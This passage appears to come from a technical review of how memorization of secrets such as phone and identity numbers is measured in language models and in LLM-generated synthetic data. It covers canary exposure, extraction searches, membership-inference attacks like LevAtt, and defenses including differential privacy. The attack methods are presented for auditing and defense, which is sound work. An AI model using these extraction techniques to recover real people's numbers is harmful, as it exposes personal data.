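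The simpler way is to score a random sample of the alternatives and estimate exposure from the share that are at least as likely as the canary. If 20 of 10,000 are, the estimated exposure is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. If none are, the evaluator learns only that the exposure is high, probably above 11.7 bits, and can't tell from the sample whether the canary ranks first or 10,000th among a billion.

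To get beyond this limit, the researchers fit a curve to the sampled log-perplexities and calculate what fraction of the curve's area lies below the canary's value. They use a skew-normal curve, which is a bell curve that can lean to one side. If the curve were an ordinary bell curve with a mean of 40 bits and a standard deviation of 4, a canary at 20 bits would be five standard deviations below the mean. Only about one value in 3.5 million is that low, so the canary's exposure would be 21.7 bits, even if the evaluator had scored only 10,000 alternatives.

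In the nine-digit experiment, a statistical test on a million scores found no significant deviation from the fitted curve. But the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where a million scores include few values or none, and where candidates that nearly match the canary are concentrated. The fit could also fail for phone numbers, because a model that predicts some area codes well and others badly may produce a distribution of scores with two peaks instead of one.

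True exposure can't exceed log₂ |*R*|, but the estimate has no upper limit, so it can separate canaries that barely rank first from those that are far ahead. With a randomness space of about 2³⁰, Carlini and colleagues could always extract the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31.

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates a baseline for the score. If a model has memorized nothing and the ranks are random, the median exposure is 1 and the mean is about 1.44. The mean is higher because the logarithm gives extra weight to canaries that happen to rank near the top. A quarter of the canaries will have an exposure of 2 or more. An average of 1.4 bits over many canaries is therefore not a sign of memorization.

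Jagielski also converts exposure into the error rates of a membership test. If the median exposure is 5, a threshold at the median canary's loss detects half of the canaries and wrongly flags 1 in 2⁵ (about 3%) of the secrets that were never inserted.

### Real secrets in the Enron emails

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether models memorize secrets that nobody planted. They found ten payment card and Social Security numbers that Enron employees had sent by email. For each employee who had sent at least one of them, they trained a separate model on that employee's messages. They then estimated the exposure of each number and tried to extract it with a search that always extends the most likely partial number first.

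| Type | Exposure of extracted numbers | Exposure of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 52, 48 | 36, 29 |
| Social Security number | 32 | 22, 16, 13, 13, 10 |

The search recovered three of the ten. The maximum exposure is about 53 bits for a 16-digit number and 30 for a nine-digit one, so the value of 32, which exceeds the nine-digit maximum, must come from a fitted curve. The difference in maximums also explains why the search found a Social Security number with an exposure of 32 but missed a card number with an exposure of 36. At 36 bits, roughly 150,000 other card numbers would still rank higher.

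These were small models, each trained repeatedly on a few megabytes of one person's email. The researchers also tested the much larger model behind Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. That model had millions of parameters and was trained on billions of word sequences written by millions of users. The canaries were phrases of five or seven random words. The first two and last two words were known context, and the one or three words in the middle were the secret. The researchers inserted them between one and 10,000 times.

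Canaries that appeared only a few times had negligible exposure. Even with 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, which puts the canary in the top thousandth of the alternatives. This is clear evidence of memorization, but it is little help in guessing the canary, and the extraction search also failed. If the vocabulary had 20,000 words, for example, there would be eight trillion ways to fill three blanks, and about eight billion of them would still rank above the canary.

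One insertion was enough in the small news model, while 10,000 weren't enough in Smart Compose, largely because of how often the canary appeared in each model's training relative to other text. The news model trained on the same few megabytes many times. On a tenth of that text, estimated exposure was already 3 after one pass and 8 after three.

Exposure is useful for comparing training methods. Without special protection, the canary in the news text had an estimated exposure of 31. *Differential privacy*, a family of methods that limit each record's influence on the model and add noise, reduced this to 3.6 or less, even at settings too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Common methods for reducing overfitting, such as dropout, didn't prevent extraction.

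### Four-digit codes at OpenAI

The lookup results from Enron showed how strongly repetition matters. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that several other choices in a canary test can matter just as much as the number of insertions. They fine-tuned existing models on tasks such as rewriting emails and added canaries with four-digit codes. They could score all 10,000 possible codes, and the maximum exposure was 13.29.

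Every canary had a code in the answer that the model learned to write, and the researchers varied whether the input also contained the code. In the *visible* condition, a rough draft of an email might end with the code, and the model had to copy it into the polished version. In the *redacted* condition, the draft had a blank in place of the code, so the model could get the code right only by learning which code went with which email. The researchers then hid the code in all inputs and measured exposure.

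The next table shows results from two of the models. GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify customers' banking questions, and each of its canaries contained a made-up customer name and a four-digit reference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images, learned to find buttons and fields in screenshots, and its canaries contained longer codes of letters and digits.

| Model | Code in the training input | Appearances | Median exposure | Maximum |
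|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | visible | 64 | below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | redacted | 16 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | visible | 128 | 1.39 | 14.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | redacted | 4 | 14.29 | 14.29 |

After 64 repetitions with the code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B had learned to copy the code but had learned almost nothing about which code belonged to which customer. When the researchers put a different code in the input, the model wrote the new code every time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91.2% of the time.

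Real training data contains both situations. In a support transcript, a customer may give a phone number and the agent may read it back, which resembles the visible condition. If the agent looks up the number and is the first to mention it, the model has to predict it without an earlier copy in the transcript. A canary test that uses only one kind of record could give a badly wrong estimate of the risk to the other kind.

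Some inputs contained the code in disguise, for example as a binary number or a series of fruit names encoding the digits. Exposure for these inputs mostly fell between the two extremes. In the email task, after each canary had appeared 64 times, greedy decoding recovered all 64 redacted codes but none of the visible or disguised ones. Exposure was still above the baseline for several models trained on disguised codes, so it can detect traces of memorization that a test of the model's output would miss.

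Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared in training. In the email task, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on each of 64 redacted canaries eight times. When the researchers moved these appearances from the first fifth of training to the last, median exposure rose from 3.26 to 6.80, or from about 1,040th place among the 10,000 codes to about 90th. With GPT-OSS-20B, the same move raised or lowered exposure depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

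| Learning rate | Eight appearances in the first fifth | In the middle fifth | In the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling toward the end | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, later steps partly overwrite what the model learned earlier, while with a falling one, the last steps change the weights so little that eight late appearances of a canary have almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with a falling learning rate, canaries that appeared twice had higher exposure when the appearances were 125 steps apart than when they were 16 steps apart.

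Surprisingly, canaries had higher exposure when the training data also included other canaries that appeared more often. In GPT-OSS-20B, the median exposure was 3.36 when every canary appeared four times. When the training data also included more frequent canaries, those that appeared four times reached the maximum exposure of 13.29. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding frequent canaries raised the median for canaries that appeared only once from 4.11 to 6.99.

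More canaries also meant fewer ordinary examples, so these comparisons changed two things at once. A further experiment with Qwen3-4B changed only the order of the examples. A second group of 64 canaries came either shortly before or shortly after the group under test. Exposure was higher for 86% of the tested canaries when the second group came first, with a median increase of 4.77 bits.

The explanation may be that the earlier group teaches the model the format. But when the researchers replaced those 64 canaries with 512 different ones that appeared once each, the tested group's median exposure was 1.16, compared with 7.21 after the repeated group and 1.91 with no second group. This was a single training run, and the cause is still unknown. Borkar and colleagues saw a related effect when they doubled the number of email addresses in their training data.

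A phone number's risk may therefore depend partly on how many other phone numbers the model is learning around the same time. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that their results show trends in fine-tuning and can't be used to calculate the risk for natural private records.

### Canary design

Canary tests by model developers have often found little memorization, while extraction attacks on released models have recovered a good deal of memorized text. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to the choice of canaries. Developers have typically used random tokens, whereas an extraction attack finds whatever the model memorized best.

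They fine-tuned ten models on chat data with about a thousand canaries. Each canary was an ordinary text followed by a secret, usually a single token. The secret was a random token, one of the rarest tokens in the data, half of an unlikely pair, or a new token that the model had never seen. The table shows how many canaries a simple loss test detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Random token | Rare token | Unlikely pair | New token |
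|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the canary from a random token to a new one raised the detection rate from 4.2% to 49.6%, with no change to the model or the test. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, the new token did worse than a random one. Detection also dropped sharply when the models learned to predict the whole text, as they do in pretraining, instead of only the secret. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rates fell to 0.8% with random tokens and 13.2% with new ones.

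These designs are good for finding the worst case but less informative about phone numbers, which consist of common digit tokens in a familiar arrangement. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* that an unusual canary stands out, but a model that trains only a small set of added parameters may fail to learn one that is too strange. They had a model write canary emails at a high temperature, which makes the wording odd but still readable, and found that the best degree of oddness increased with the number of trainable parameters. They also withheld an equal number of canaries from training and subtracted any endings the model guessed correctly for those.

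*Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) used canaries that looked like network addresses and computer names in security reports. Some came from address ranges reserved for documentation, and others followed realistic patterns. Exposure was higher for the realistic canaries in three of the four models. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, it was 4.88 for the realistic canaries and 3.85 for the reserved ones. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned the reserved ranges in pretraining and gave similar probabilities to every address in them.

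A realistic random phone number may belong to a subscriber, and the test could train the model to output it. Numbers reserved for fiction avoid this risk but may understate memorization. Each area code has only 100 of them, so the maximum exposure within one area code is 6.6 bits. A developer who uses realistic numbers should keep the test model private or train the final model without those numbers.

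Kapelinski and Kreutz also show that exposure can easily mislead someone comparing training methods. Average exposure fell by 36% to 66% when they switched from basic fine-tuning to the setup that usually accompanies differential privacy, with larger batches and compressed weights. Adding differential privacy itself did not reduce exposure significantly further. Larger batches mean fewer updates to the weights, and cutting the updates from about 2,400 to 300 without changing anything else reproduced the entire drop on average. In two of the four models, the remaining exposure was 1.38 and 1.24, about what random ranks would give.

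*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting a model to private data. It estimated exposure from 256 unused canaries, so a sampled value can't exceed 8 bits. Under very strict differential privacy, exposure was around 1.44, the chance level. The type of text before the secret made little difference. The results identify prefix tuning, which trains a set of added values that steer the model, as the method most vulnerable to extraction, but the discussion calls it the least vulnerable.

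### Familiar prefixes and the choice of alternatives

Interpreting exposure assumes that the developer drew the secret uniformly from the candidates. A real phone number doesn't come from such a draw, so if an evaluator computes exposure for a number that was already in the data, the other candidates may differ from it in ways unrelated to memorization.

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, encountered this problem with models that predict where a person will go next. A route made of random places is so implausible that the model will rank any real route above it, whether or not it memorized the real one. They therefore compared each person's route with routes based on people who had similar habits. They also point out that exposure values aren't comparable between people with different numbers of plausible alternatives, since ranking first gives an exposure of 6.6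 bits among a hundred candidates and 19.9 bits among a million.

For a phone number, the implausible alternatives are those with the wrong prefix. Suppose a model has learned that numbers for museums in one city often start with (202) 555, but has learned nothing about the last four digits of the Norvale Museum's number, (202) 555-0142. It ranks the 10,000 numbers in that block above all others, in an arbitrary order, and the museum's number comes 5,000th. The table compares this model with one that has memorized the whole number and ranks it first.

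| Alternatives | Number of candidates | Exposure if only the prefix is known | If the whole number is memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| All well-formed US numbers | 6.4 billion | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| Same area code | 8 million | 10.6 | 22.9 |
| Same area code and block | 10,000 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

The museum number's exposure of 20 bits reflects only its prefix, so it isn't strong evidence that the model memorized the full number. Compared with other numbers in the same block, it is at chance level. The unextracted Enron card numbers, with exposures of 29 and 36, are ambiguous for the same reason. If the model had learned a six-digit issuer prefix from other emails, the prefix alone could account for nearly 20 bits.

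Kapelinski and Kreutz avoided this by ranking each canary against 100 valid variants with the same beginning or ending, such as addresses on the same network. Average exposure in the unprotected models ranged from 3.49 to 4.98 out of a possible 6.66, equivalent to ranking about ninth and third, respectively, among 101 candidates. These scores are much lower than 20 bits, but they reflect the specific value.

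A code that ranks first in a sample may not rank first among all possible codes. In the screenshot task at OpenAI, the codes came from a space of 8.8 trillion, but the researchers ranked each one against only 19,999 others. A code that came first had the maximum exposure of 14.29, yet hundreds of millions of unsampled codes could have ranked above it.

Some real strings satisfy the assumption of a uniform draw. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses file hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses, which programs generate in a known way and which are common in training data. An evaluator can generate new strings of the same type after training and rank the real one against them. This lets the evaluator apply the idea to an existing model whose training they didn't control.

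A single string provides weak evidence. In tests on Pythia-12B with 127 new strings for each real one, the loss score had an AUROC of 0.718 for training strings from GitHub but only 0.503 for those from the forum site Stack Exchange. With 100 strings from one source, a combined test correctly identified all the training sources and none of the held-out ones. The new strings have to match the format of the real ones exactly, because even a difference in capitalization produced false positives.

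Randomly generated access keys also qualify, but phone numbers don't, because carriers assign them in blocks, businesses pick memorable ones, and some endings are more common in text. Even ranking a phone number only against others in its block, with obvious patterns excluded, therefore gives an approximation with an unknown error.

### Exposure of an emitted number

Exposure measures how a secret ranks against the alternatives, not how likely the model is to emit it. A code with a probability of 0.02% can rank first among 10,000 if every other code is less likely. Its exposure is then 13.3 bits, the maximum, but the model will write it only about once in 5,000 tries. The canary 281265017 ranked first among a billion numbers, yet the digit most likely to follow "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have produced the wrong first digit.

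In the other direction, there is a firm link. If a model emits a number with probability *q*, at most 1/*q* numbers can be that likely, so the number's rank is at most 1/*q* and

exposure ≥ log₂ (|*R*| × *q*).

A nine-digit number that appears in 1% of answers therefore has an exposure of at least 23 bits, whether the model recalled it or has an arbitrary preference for it. Because of the selection problem, an evaluator who takes a number from a model's output and computes its exposure will often get a high score and learn nothing new. Exposure measures how much a training process memorizes secrets chosen in advance. It can't by itself determine whether an identifier the model has already produced was memorized or invented.

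Outsiders usually can't run the test because they don't control training and can't get the token probabilities needed to rank thousands of candidates. Marek and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini partly for this reason.

Canary results can still help a developer estimate how likely recall is before a search. Suppose a company plants 500 fake order numbers in its support records, once each, and can't get the trained model to produce any of them. If the model later outputs a real order number that occurs in only one record, recall is a less likely explanation than it would be for a number that occurs in hundreds. This inference depends on how closely the canaries match the real record, including whether the number was visible in the input, when the record appeared in training, and how many similar numbers were around it.

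## Auditing synthetic records

Hospitals, banks and public agencies often can't share their records, so some of them have a language model write substitutes with similar statistics. Recipients get a table or a set of texts but usually no access to the model, so they can't compute exposure or run any other test that needs the model's probabilities.

Developers commonly use one of two methods to generate records with a language model. They can write each real row as a line of text, fine-tune the model on these lines and sample new ones. They can also put some real rows in the prompt and ask for more like them, which takes no training and suits small datasets. If the model then outputs a real number, it may be copying the number from the prompt rather than recalling it from training, but the harm to the number's holder is the same.

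Identifier columns are the best test of copying. Many patients are 34 and have high blood pressure, so a synthetic row with those values is little evidence of copying. An identity number belongs to one person, and a generator can learn little from a column of them beyond the format and the numbers themselves. If a synthetic table contains more of the source's identity numbers than chance would produce, the generator has copied some of them.

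### Exact matches and phantom disclosures

The simplest audit counts the synthetic identifiers that also occur in the source records. Counting strings that only look like personal data is much less informative. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports such strings in 0.5% to 1.2% of its synthetic samples but does not assume that they all came from the private data.

Even a match with a real record can be an accident. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens. They divide the records at random into two groups and give the generator only one. Then they search the output for details that are unique to one person in either group. They call a match with the group withheld from the generator a *phantom disclosure*. In a dataset of financial records, 271 of 763 matches with personal data were phantoms.

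Suppose a hospital splits 20,000 patients into two equal groups and generates a table from the first. If the table contains the phone numbers of 50 patients from the first group and 30 from the second, about 20 of the first group's matches are due to copying, though the hospital can't tell which 20. The second, held-out group gives the chance-match rate, which already reflects any preference the generator has for local area codes and any numbers the underlying model learned in pretraining.

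Amin and colleagues turn these counts into a statistical test that requires no access to the model. The test can show that a table leaks, but passing it doesn't prove that the table is safe.

### Distance to the closest record

Exact matching misses rows that the generator has copied with small changes. Many audits therefore measure the *distance to the closest record*,

DCR(*x*, *S*) = the smallest *d*(*x*, *s*) over all rows *s* in *S*,

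where *x* is a row from one table, *S* is another table and *d* is a measure of distance. Typically *d* combines the differences between numeric columns, adjusted for their spread, with a fixed penalty for each category that differs. A distance of zero between a synthetic row and a real one means that the generator has reproduced the whole row, as *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) explains.

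Real people can also resemble one another, so auditors need a baseline. For example, *ReMIA* (2026) measures the share of training rows that are closer to the synthetic table than to a held-out set of real rows. A share well above 50% suggests leakage. Density-based attacks also measure closeness but consider more than one neighbor. They count the synthetic rows near a candidate row, or fit a smooth curve to the synthetic data and measure its height there.

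Numeric distance doesn't work for identifiers. The next table compares three synthetic rows with one real row, all four made up for this example. The real row has the identity number 666418299 (no US Social Security number starts with 666), an age of 34 and an income of 41,200. The row distance assumes standard deviations of 290,000 for the identity number, 15 years for age and 25,000 for income. *Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another.

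| Synthetic row | Numeric row distance | Edit distance, identity number | Edit distance, whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666418300, 35, 41,900 | 0.07 | 3 | 5 |
| 666418299, 71, 98,500 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |
| 666918299, 36, 40,000 | 1.73 | 1 | 4 |

The first row is almost a copy by numeric distance because its identity number is only one higher than the real one, but consecutive numbers can belong to unrelated people. The second row looks the most distant because the age and income differ, but it contains the real person's exact number. The third row repeats eight of the nine digits, but the changed digit moves the number by half a million.

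Treating an identity number as a category helps only a little, because a copied number then removes just one of many penalties from the distance between two records. Some audits omit categorical columns. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026), which studies tables generated from examples in the prompt, calculates distance from numeric columns only. An auditor who used this method on a table that stores identity numbers as text would never compare those numbers.

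Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found that closest-record distance is unreliable even for ordinary columns. They examined a common test that passes a synthetic table if its closest rows are no nearer to the training data than held-out real rows are. In seven of nine combinations of dataset and generator, every synthetic table passed, yet membership inference against the same tables often worked. In one of these combinations, they attacked all 1,000 training records and reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

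The most vulnerable record in the study was the only one in a census dataset with "Holland-Netherlands" as the native country. Generators trained on this record produced that value in 92% of their synthetic tables, and generators trained without it never did. The distance test missed this because the synthetic rows with that value differed from the real record in other columns. In a table with identity numbers, every row contains a unique value of this kind.

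Yao and colleagues recommend replacing distance tests with membership inference. To attack these generators, they trained 1,000 models for each target record, which takes too much computation for a routine check of a large customer table. Counting exact matches in each identifier column takes little computation and would catch the equivalent of "Holland-Netherlands", but not leaks that involve combinations of columns.

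### An attack based on edit distance

Language models write numbers as text, so they may copy digits without copying a row's numeric values closely. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, tested this with an attack called LevAtt. It writes each row as a string and gives a candidate row *x* the score

score(*x*) = −(smallest edit distance between *x* and any synthetic row).

A score near zero means some synthetic row is nearly identical to the candidate, which suggests the generator was trained on the candidate. The attacker needs the synthetic table and a candidate row, but no access to the model or knowledge of how it works.

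For generation from examples, the researchers used 35 public datasets. They put 32, 64 or 128 rows in the prompt and generated the same number of synthetic rows. With three random seeds, this came to 315 planned runs per model, a few of which failed because a dataset was too large. They then tested whether LevAtt could distinguish the example rows from an equal number of held-out rows.

| Model | AUROC, all runs | True positive rate at 10% false positives, all runs | AUROC, best 20 runs | True positive rate at zero false positives, best 20 runs |
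|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 28% | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 13% | 0.60 | 1% |

In some cases, Llama and TabPFN-v2 leaked much more than their averages suggest. GPT-4o-mini leaked little, and the 20 runs where the attack scored highest aren't evidence of a vulnerable subset. Each run had so few rows that the top 20 of 315 would average an AUROC of about 0.6 even if the attack were guessing at random.

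Ward and colleagues suggest that larger models leak more. The table only weakly supports this, because TabPFN-v2, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, leaked more than GPT-4o-mini. Models copied more when given fewer examples. Llama's average AUROC was 0.67 with 32 rows and 0.60 with 128.

On MoneyBall, a dataset of baseball statistics, LevAtt separated all 128 example rows given to TabPFN-v2 from the held-out rows without an error. Attacks based on numeric distance and density failed to detect this leakage. The result is hard to explain by digit copying alone, because TabPFN-v2 is a model for tables that receives numbers as numeric values instead of text. Before accepting a perfect score, an auditor should check that the example rows and the held-out rows have the same number format, because a difference in decimal places could separate the groups by itself.

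The fine-tuned generators leaked less. Ward and colleagues trained them on five datasets and tested up to 1,000 training rows and 1,000 held-out rows from each.

| Generator | AUROC across the datasets |
|---|---|
| REaLTabFormer, based on GPT-2 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Other language-model generators without differential privacy | 0.50–0.64 |
| CTGAN and TVAE, which don't write rows as text | 0.48–0.51 |

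REaLTabFormer is trained with a safeguard based on numeric distance to the closest record, but it evidently still copies digits. It also leaked more when it generated more rows. On one dataset, the AUROC rose by up to 0.20 when the synthetic table grew from the size of the training set to ten times that size. Releasing a larger table gives each memorized row more chances to appear.

### From measurements to identity numbers

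These datasets contained ordinary measurements and categories, such as house prices, concrete strength and wine acidity. None of the experiments tested whether a generator would copy identity numbers, so the results apply only partly to such numbers.

Copying would be easier to recognize in identity numbers than in house prices, because many houses have similar prices but two random nine-digit numbers seldom match. If a generator invents 10,000 of these numbers uniformly at random and the source table has 10,000 real ones, the expected number of exact matches is 0.1, so even three would be strong evidence of copying. About eight pairs would differ in just one digit by chance, so a few near misses are not a concern.

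An auditor should score the identifier column separately. In the invented rows above, the row with the real person's number and the row with the next number both have a whole-row edit distance of 5. A copied identifier affects the whole-row score less as the row gets longer.

It is uncertain whether a generator would copy identity numbers as often as measurements. Ward and colleagues found that leakage from REaLTabFormer increased with the number of digits per row and leveled off at about 100 digits. But they lengthened the rows by adding ten-digit columns, so the experiment doesn't show that longer numbers are easier to copy than shorter ones. An identity number is harder to memorize than a typical measurement because nothing else in the row helps to predict it. A table of transactions, where a customer's number appears many times, is probably riskier than a table with one row per customer.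 If the prompt includes example records, the generator can copy identity numbers from them without having memorized any.

### Defenses that change digits

Ward and colleagues tested two defenses on REaLTabFormer. The first, Digit Modifier, changes random digits in the finished table, with a higher probability for larger values. It weakened the attack on a simulated dataset, where the AUROC had been above 0.83. But the synthetic data became much less realistic, because all the real values were close together and changing a single digit could put a value far outside their range.

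The second defense, the Tendency-based Logit Processor, flattens the model's preferences during generation so that less likely digits come up more often. The attack's AUROC fell from as high as 0.79 to 0.55, and its true positive rate at 10% false positives fell from 48% to below 12.5%. One measure of statistical similarity to the real data barely changed, but prediction models made larger errors when trained on the protected data than on unprotected synthetic data. The researchers strengthened the defense until their own attack fell below a chosen threshold, so the final 0.55 was a target and is weak evidence of how well other attacks would do.

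Both defenses work poorly for identifiers. If Digit Modifier changes each digit with a probability of 10%, 39% of copied nine-digit numbers remain unchanged. The altered numbers still contain most of the original digits, will often fail a check-digit test and may belong to someone else. Because the defense changes larger values more, it would also protect people whose numbers start with 8 better than people whose numbers start with 1. If flattening the model's output distribution lowers the probability of each memorized digit from 99% to 80%, the model still writes the whole nine-digit number 13% of the time.

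### Canaries in synthetic text

Synthetic emails and reviews have no columns to compare, so researchers have planted canary passages in the private texts and looked for traces of them in the output. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each dataset and inserted about half of them, 12 times each. The model then wrote as many synthetic texts as there were originals.

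The best attack tested counts word pairs in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how likely each canary is. It compares this estimate with estimates from the output of four other models, each trained with half of the canaries. Its AUROC reached 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news. For the same canaries, an attacker with access to the model's probabilities reached 0.91 and 0.99. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as it was from the model.

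The canaries that a model memorizes best don't leave the clearest traces in its synthetic text. For strangely worded film reviews, the AUROC was 0.999 with access to the model but only 0.62 from the synthetic text, because a model asked for a review seldom writes anything so odd. In a test on film reviews with 16 insertions, canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending reached 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries that were unusual throughout. A phone number at the end of a routine email has a similar structure, so it may be more likely to resurface than a number in a strange context. This is a guess, because the unusual endings in the test were words rather than digits.

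An attack can detect a canary even if the model didn't copy a secret. Synthetic text from models trained on a canary contained on average 4.9 of the canary's four-word sequences, compared with 4.1 for models trained without it. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case. The attack mostly detects small shifts in which words occur together, which can appear in text that contains no private number.

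Mitchell and colleagues proposed a stronger audit in June 2026, along with the high-temperature canaries from the previous section. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with 3,000 canaries and had it write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those synthetic emails and measured how much the training raised the likelihood of each canary. The second model combines many weak traces that a count of word pairs would miss. The table shows how many canaries each audit detected at a 1% false positive rate.

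| Canary | Word pairs, 10 insertions | Second model, 10 insertions | Second model, 3 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written at temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Written at temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 1.8% | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | not tested |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | not tested |

Mitchell and colleagues got worse results from the word-pair audit than Meeus and colleagues did, partly because they ran it without comparison models. They also ran their own audit without them, which makes its advantage more convincing. But the last column shows how much the results depend on repetition, and most people's details aren't repeated in ten identical emails.

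Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, the second model also reproduced the next ten more often for inserted canaries than for withheld ones. Information about specific wording can therefore pass through synthetic text into another model. The researchers also designed a canary with a name, an address and a phone number, but the data audit results don't include it, so the detection rate for phone numbers is unknown.

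### What the audits can't settle

All of these audits need either the source records or a candidate record to test. LevAtt requires the attacker to already have the row whose membership is in question, although it is described as an attack that uses only synthetic data. Someone with only the synthetic table can't use LevAtt to find out which identity numbers are real. The word-pair attack requires more, because the researchers used the private dataset and the training procedure to build their comparison models.

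Because an AUROC can hide a single copied row, auditors should also list every exact identifier match.

An audit of this kind can't prove that an unfamiliar identifier was invented. Suppose a synthetic patient record contains an identity number that doesn't match any patient at the hospital. If the search covered every format, the hospital can conclude that the generator didn't copy the number unchanged from the hospital's records. But the underlying model may have reproduced it from pretraining data, or the number may differ only slightly from a patient's number. It could also belong to someone by chance.

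### Generating identifiers outside the model

A developer can avoid most of these problems by removing the identifier columns before giving the data to the model. The model generates the other columns, and an ordinary program then fills in the identifiers. If the program doesn't use the source numbers, any match with them is a coincidence. The program can also avoid numbers that belong to real people by drawing from a reserved range or using deliberately wrong check digits. If software has to accept the numbers, the program can compute correct check digits.

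The program has to preserve relationships that matter to the recipient. It should give a customer the same new number in every table, and if the number's format includes a birth date, that date should match the synthetic one. Identifiers in free text are harder to replace, because software has to find them first and may miss some.

Removing identifiers from records doesn't protect the other details in them. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, planted made-up medication names in artificial patient records and fine-tuned two models on the records. A filter that replaced names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders gave the medication names little protection because it didn't recognize them as identifiers. This doesn't show that removing an identity number fails to protect that number.

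Zhao and colleagues also had language models rewrite each record before training. Telling the models to replace rare details with plausible fictional ones protected the medication names better than simple paraphrasing did. In the paper's example, the model changed the patient's name, birth date and address, but it replaced the made-up drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug, even though the patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay. The method has no formal guarantee, and the invented phone numbers may belong to real subscribers.

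### What differential privacy guarantees

The limit that differential privacy sets on each record's influence has an exact form. A generator *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs *O*,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *O*) + δ.

Developers usually add this protection during training, but Amin and colleagues list methods that add it during generation. In one, a public model writes candidates and the private records are used to vote on them, with noise added to the votes. The list contradicts Ward and colleagues, who consider the protection incompatible with generation from examples because there is no training stage.

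For an identity number, *O* can be the set of all synthetic tables that contain it. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and, without a certain person's record, the generator would pick each nine-digit number uniformly at random. That person's number would then appear by chance with a probability of about 0.001%. If the record is included and δ is 0.001%, the guarantee limits the probability that the number appears as follows.

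| ε | e^ε | Highest possible probability that the number appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.004% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.06% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 22% |

These are upper limits, and actual leakage is often far lower. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training with ε = 8 protected the made-up medication names well even when a record appeared 64 times. But a test of a few records can't replace a strong guarantee. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) concludes that health data generated with ε = 10 resists membership inference, based on a closest-distance attack on eight records. Eight records are too few to detect a leak that affects one person in a hundred, and the attack uses the kind of distance measure that missed "Holland-Netherlands".

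Differential privacy can make synthetic data useless for training prediction models. Ward and colleagues tested a differentially private generator called DP2Stage with ε = 10, and LevAtt did no better than guessing on most datasets. But prediction models trained on DP2Stage's output also did no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.50. Models trained on the output of the other fine-tuned generators had average AUCs between 0.64 and 0.92.

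The usual guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If a customer's number appears in ten transactions, the guarantee is far weaker for all ten together, unless the developer treats everything about that customer as one record. The guarantee does not cover numbers that the model learned before it saw the private data.

Finally, differential privacy does not prevent chance matches. If a generator has learned that a hospital's phone numbers share their first six digits and invents 10,000 random four-digit endings, each number in that block has a 63% chance of appearing, whether or not its holder's record was in the data. The developer can prevent this by using a separate program to draw phone numbers from a reserved range, and can still use differential privacy for the remaining columns.
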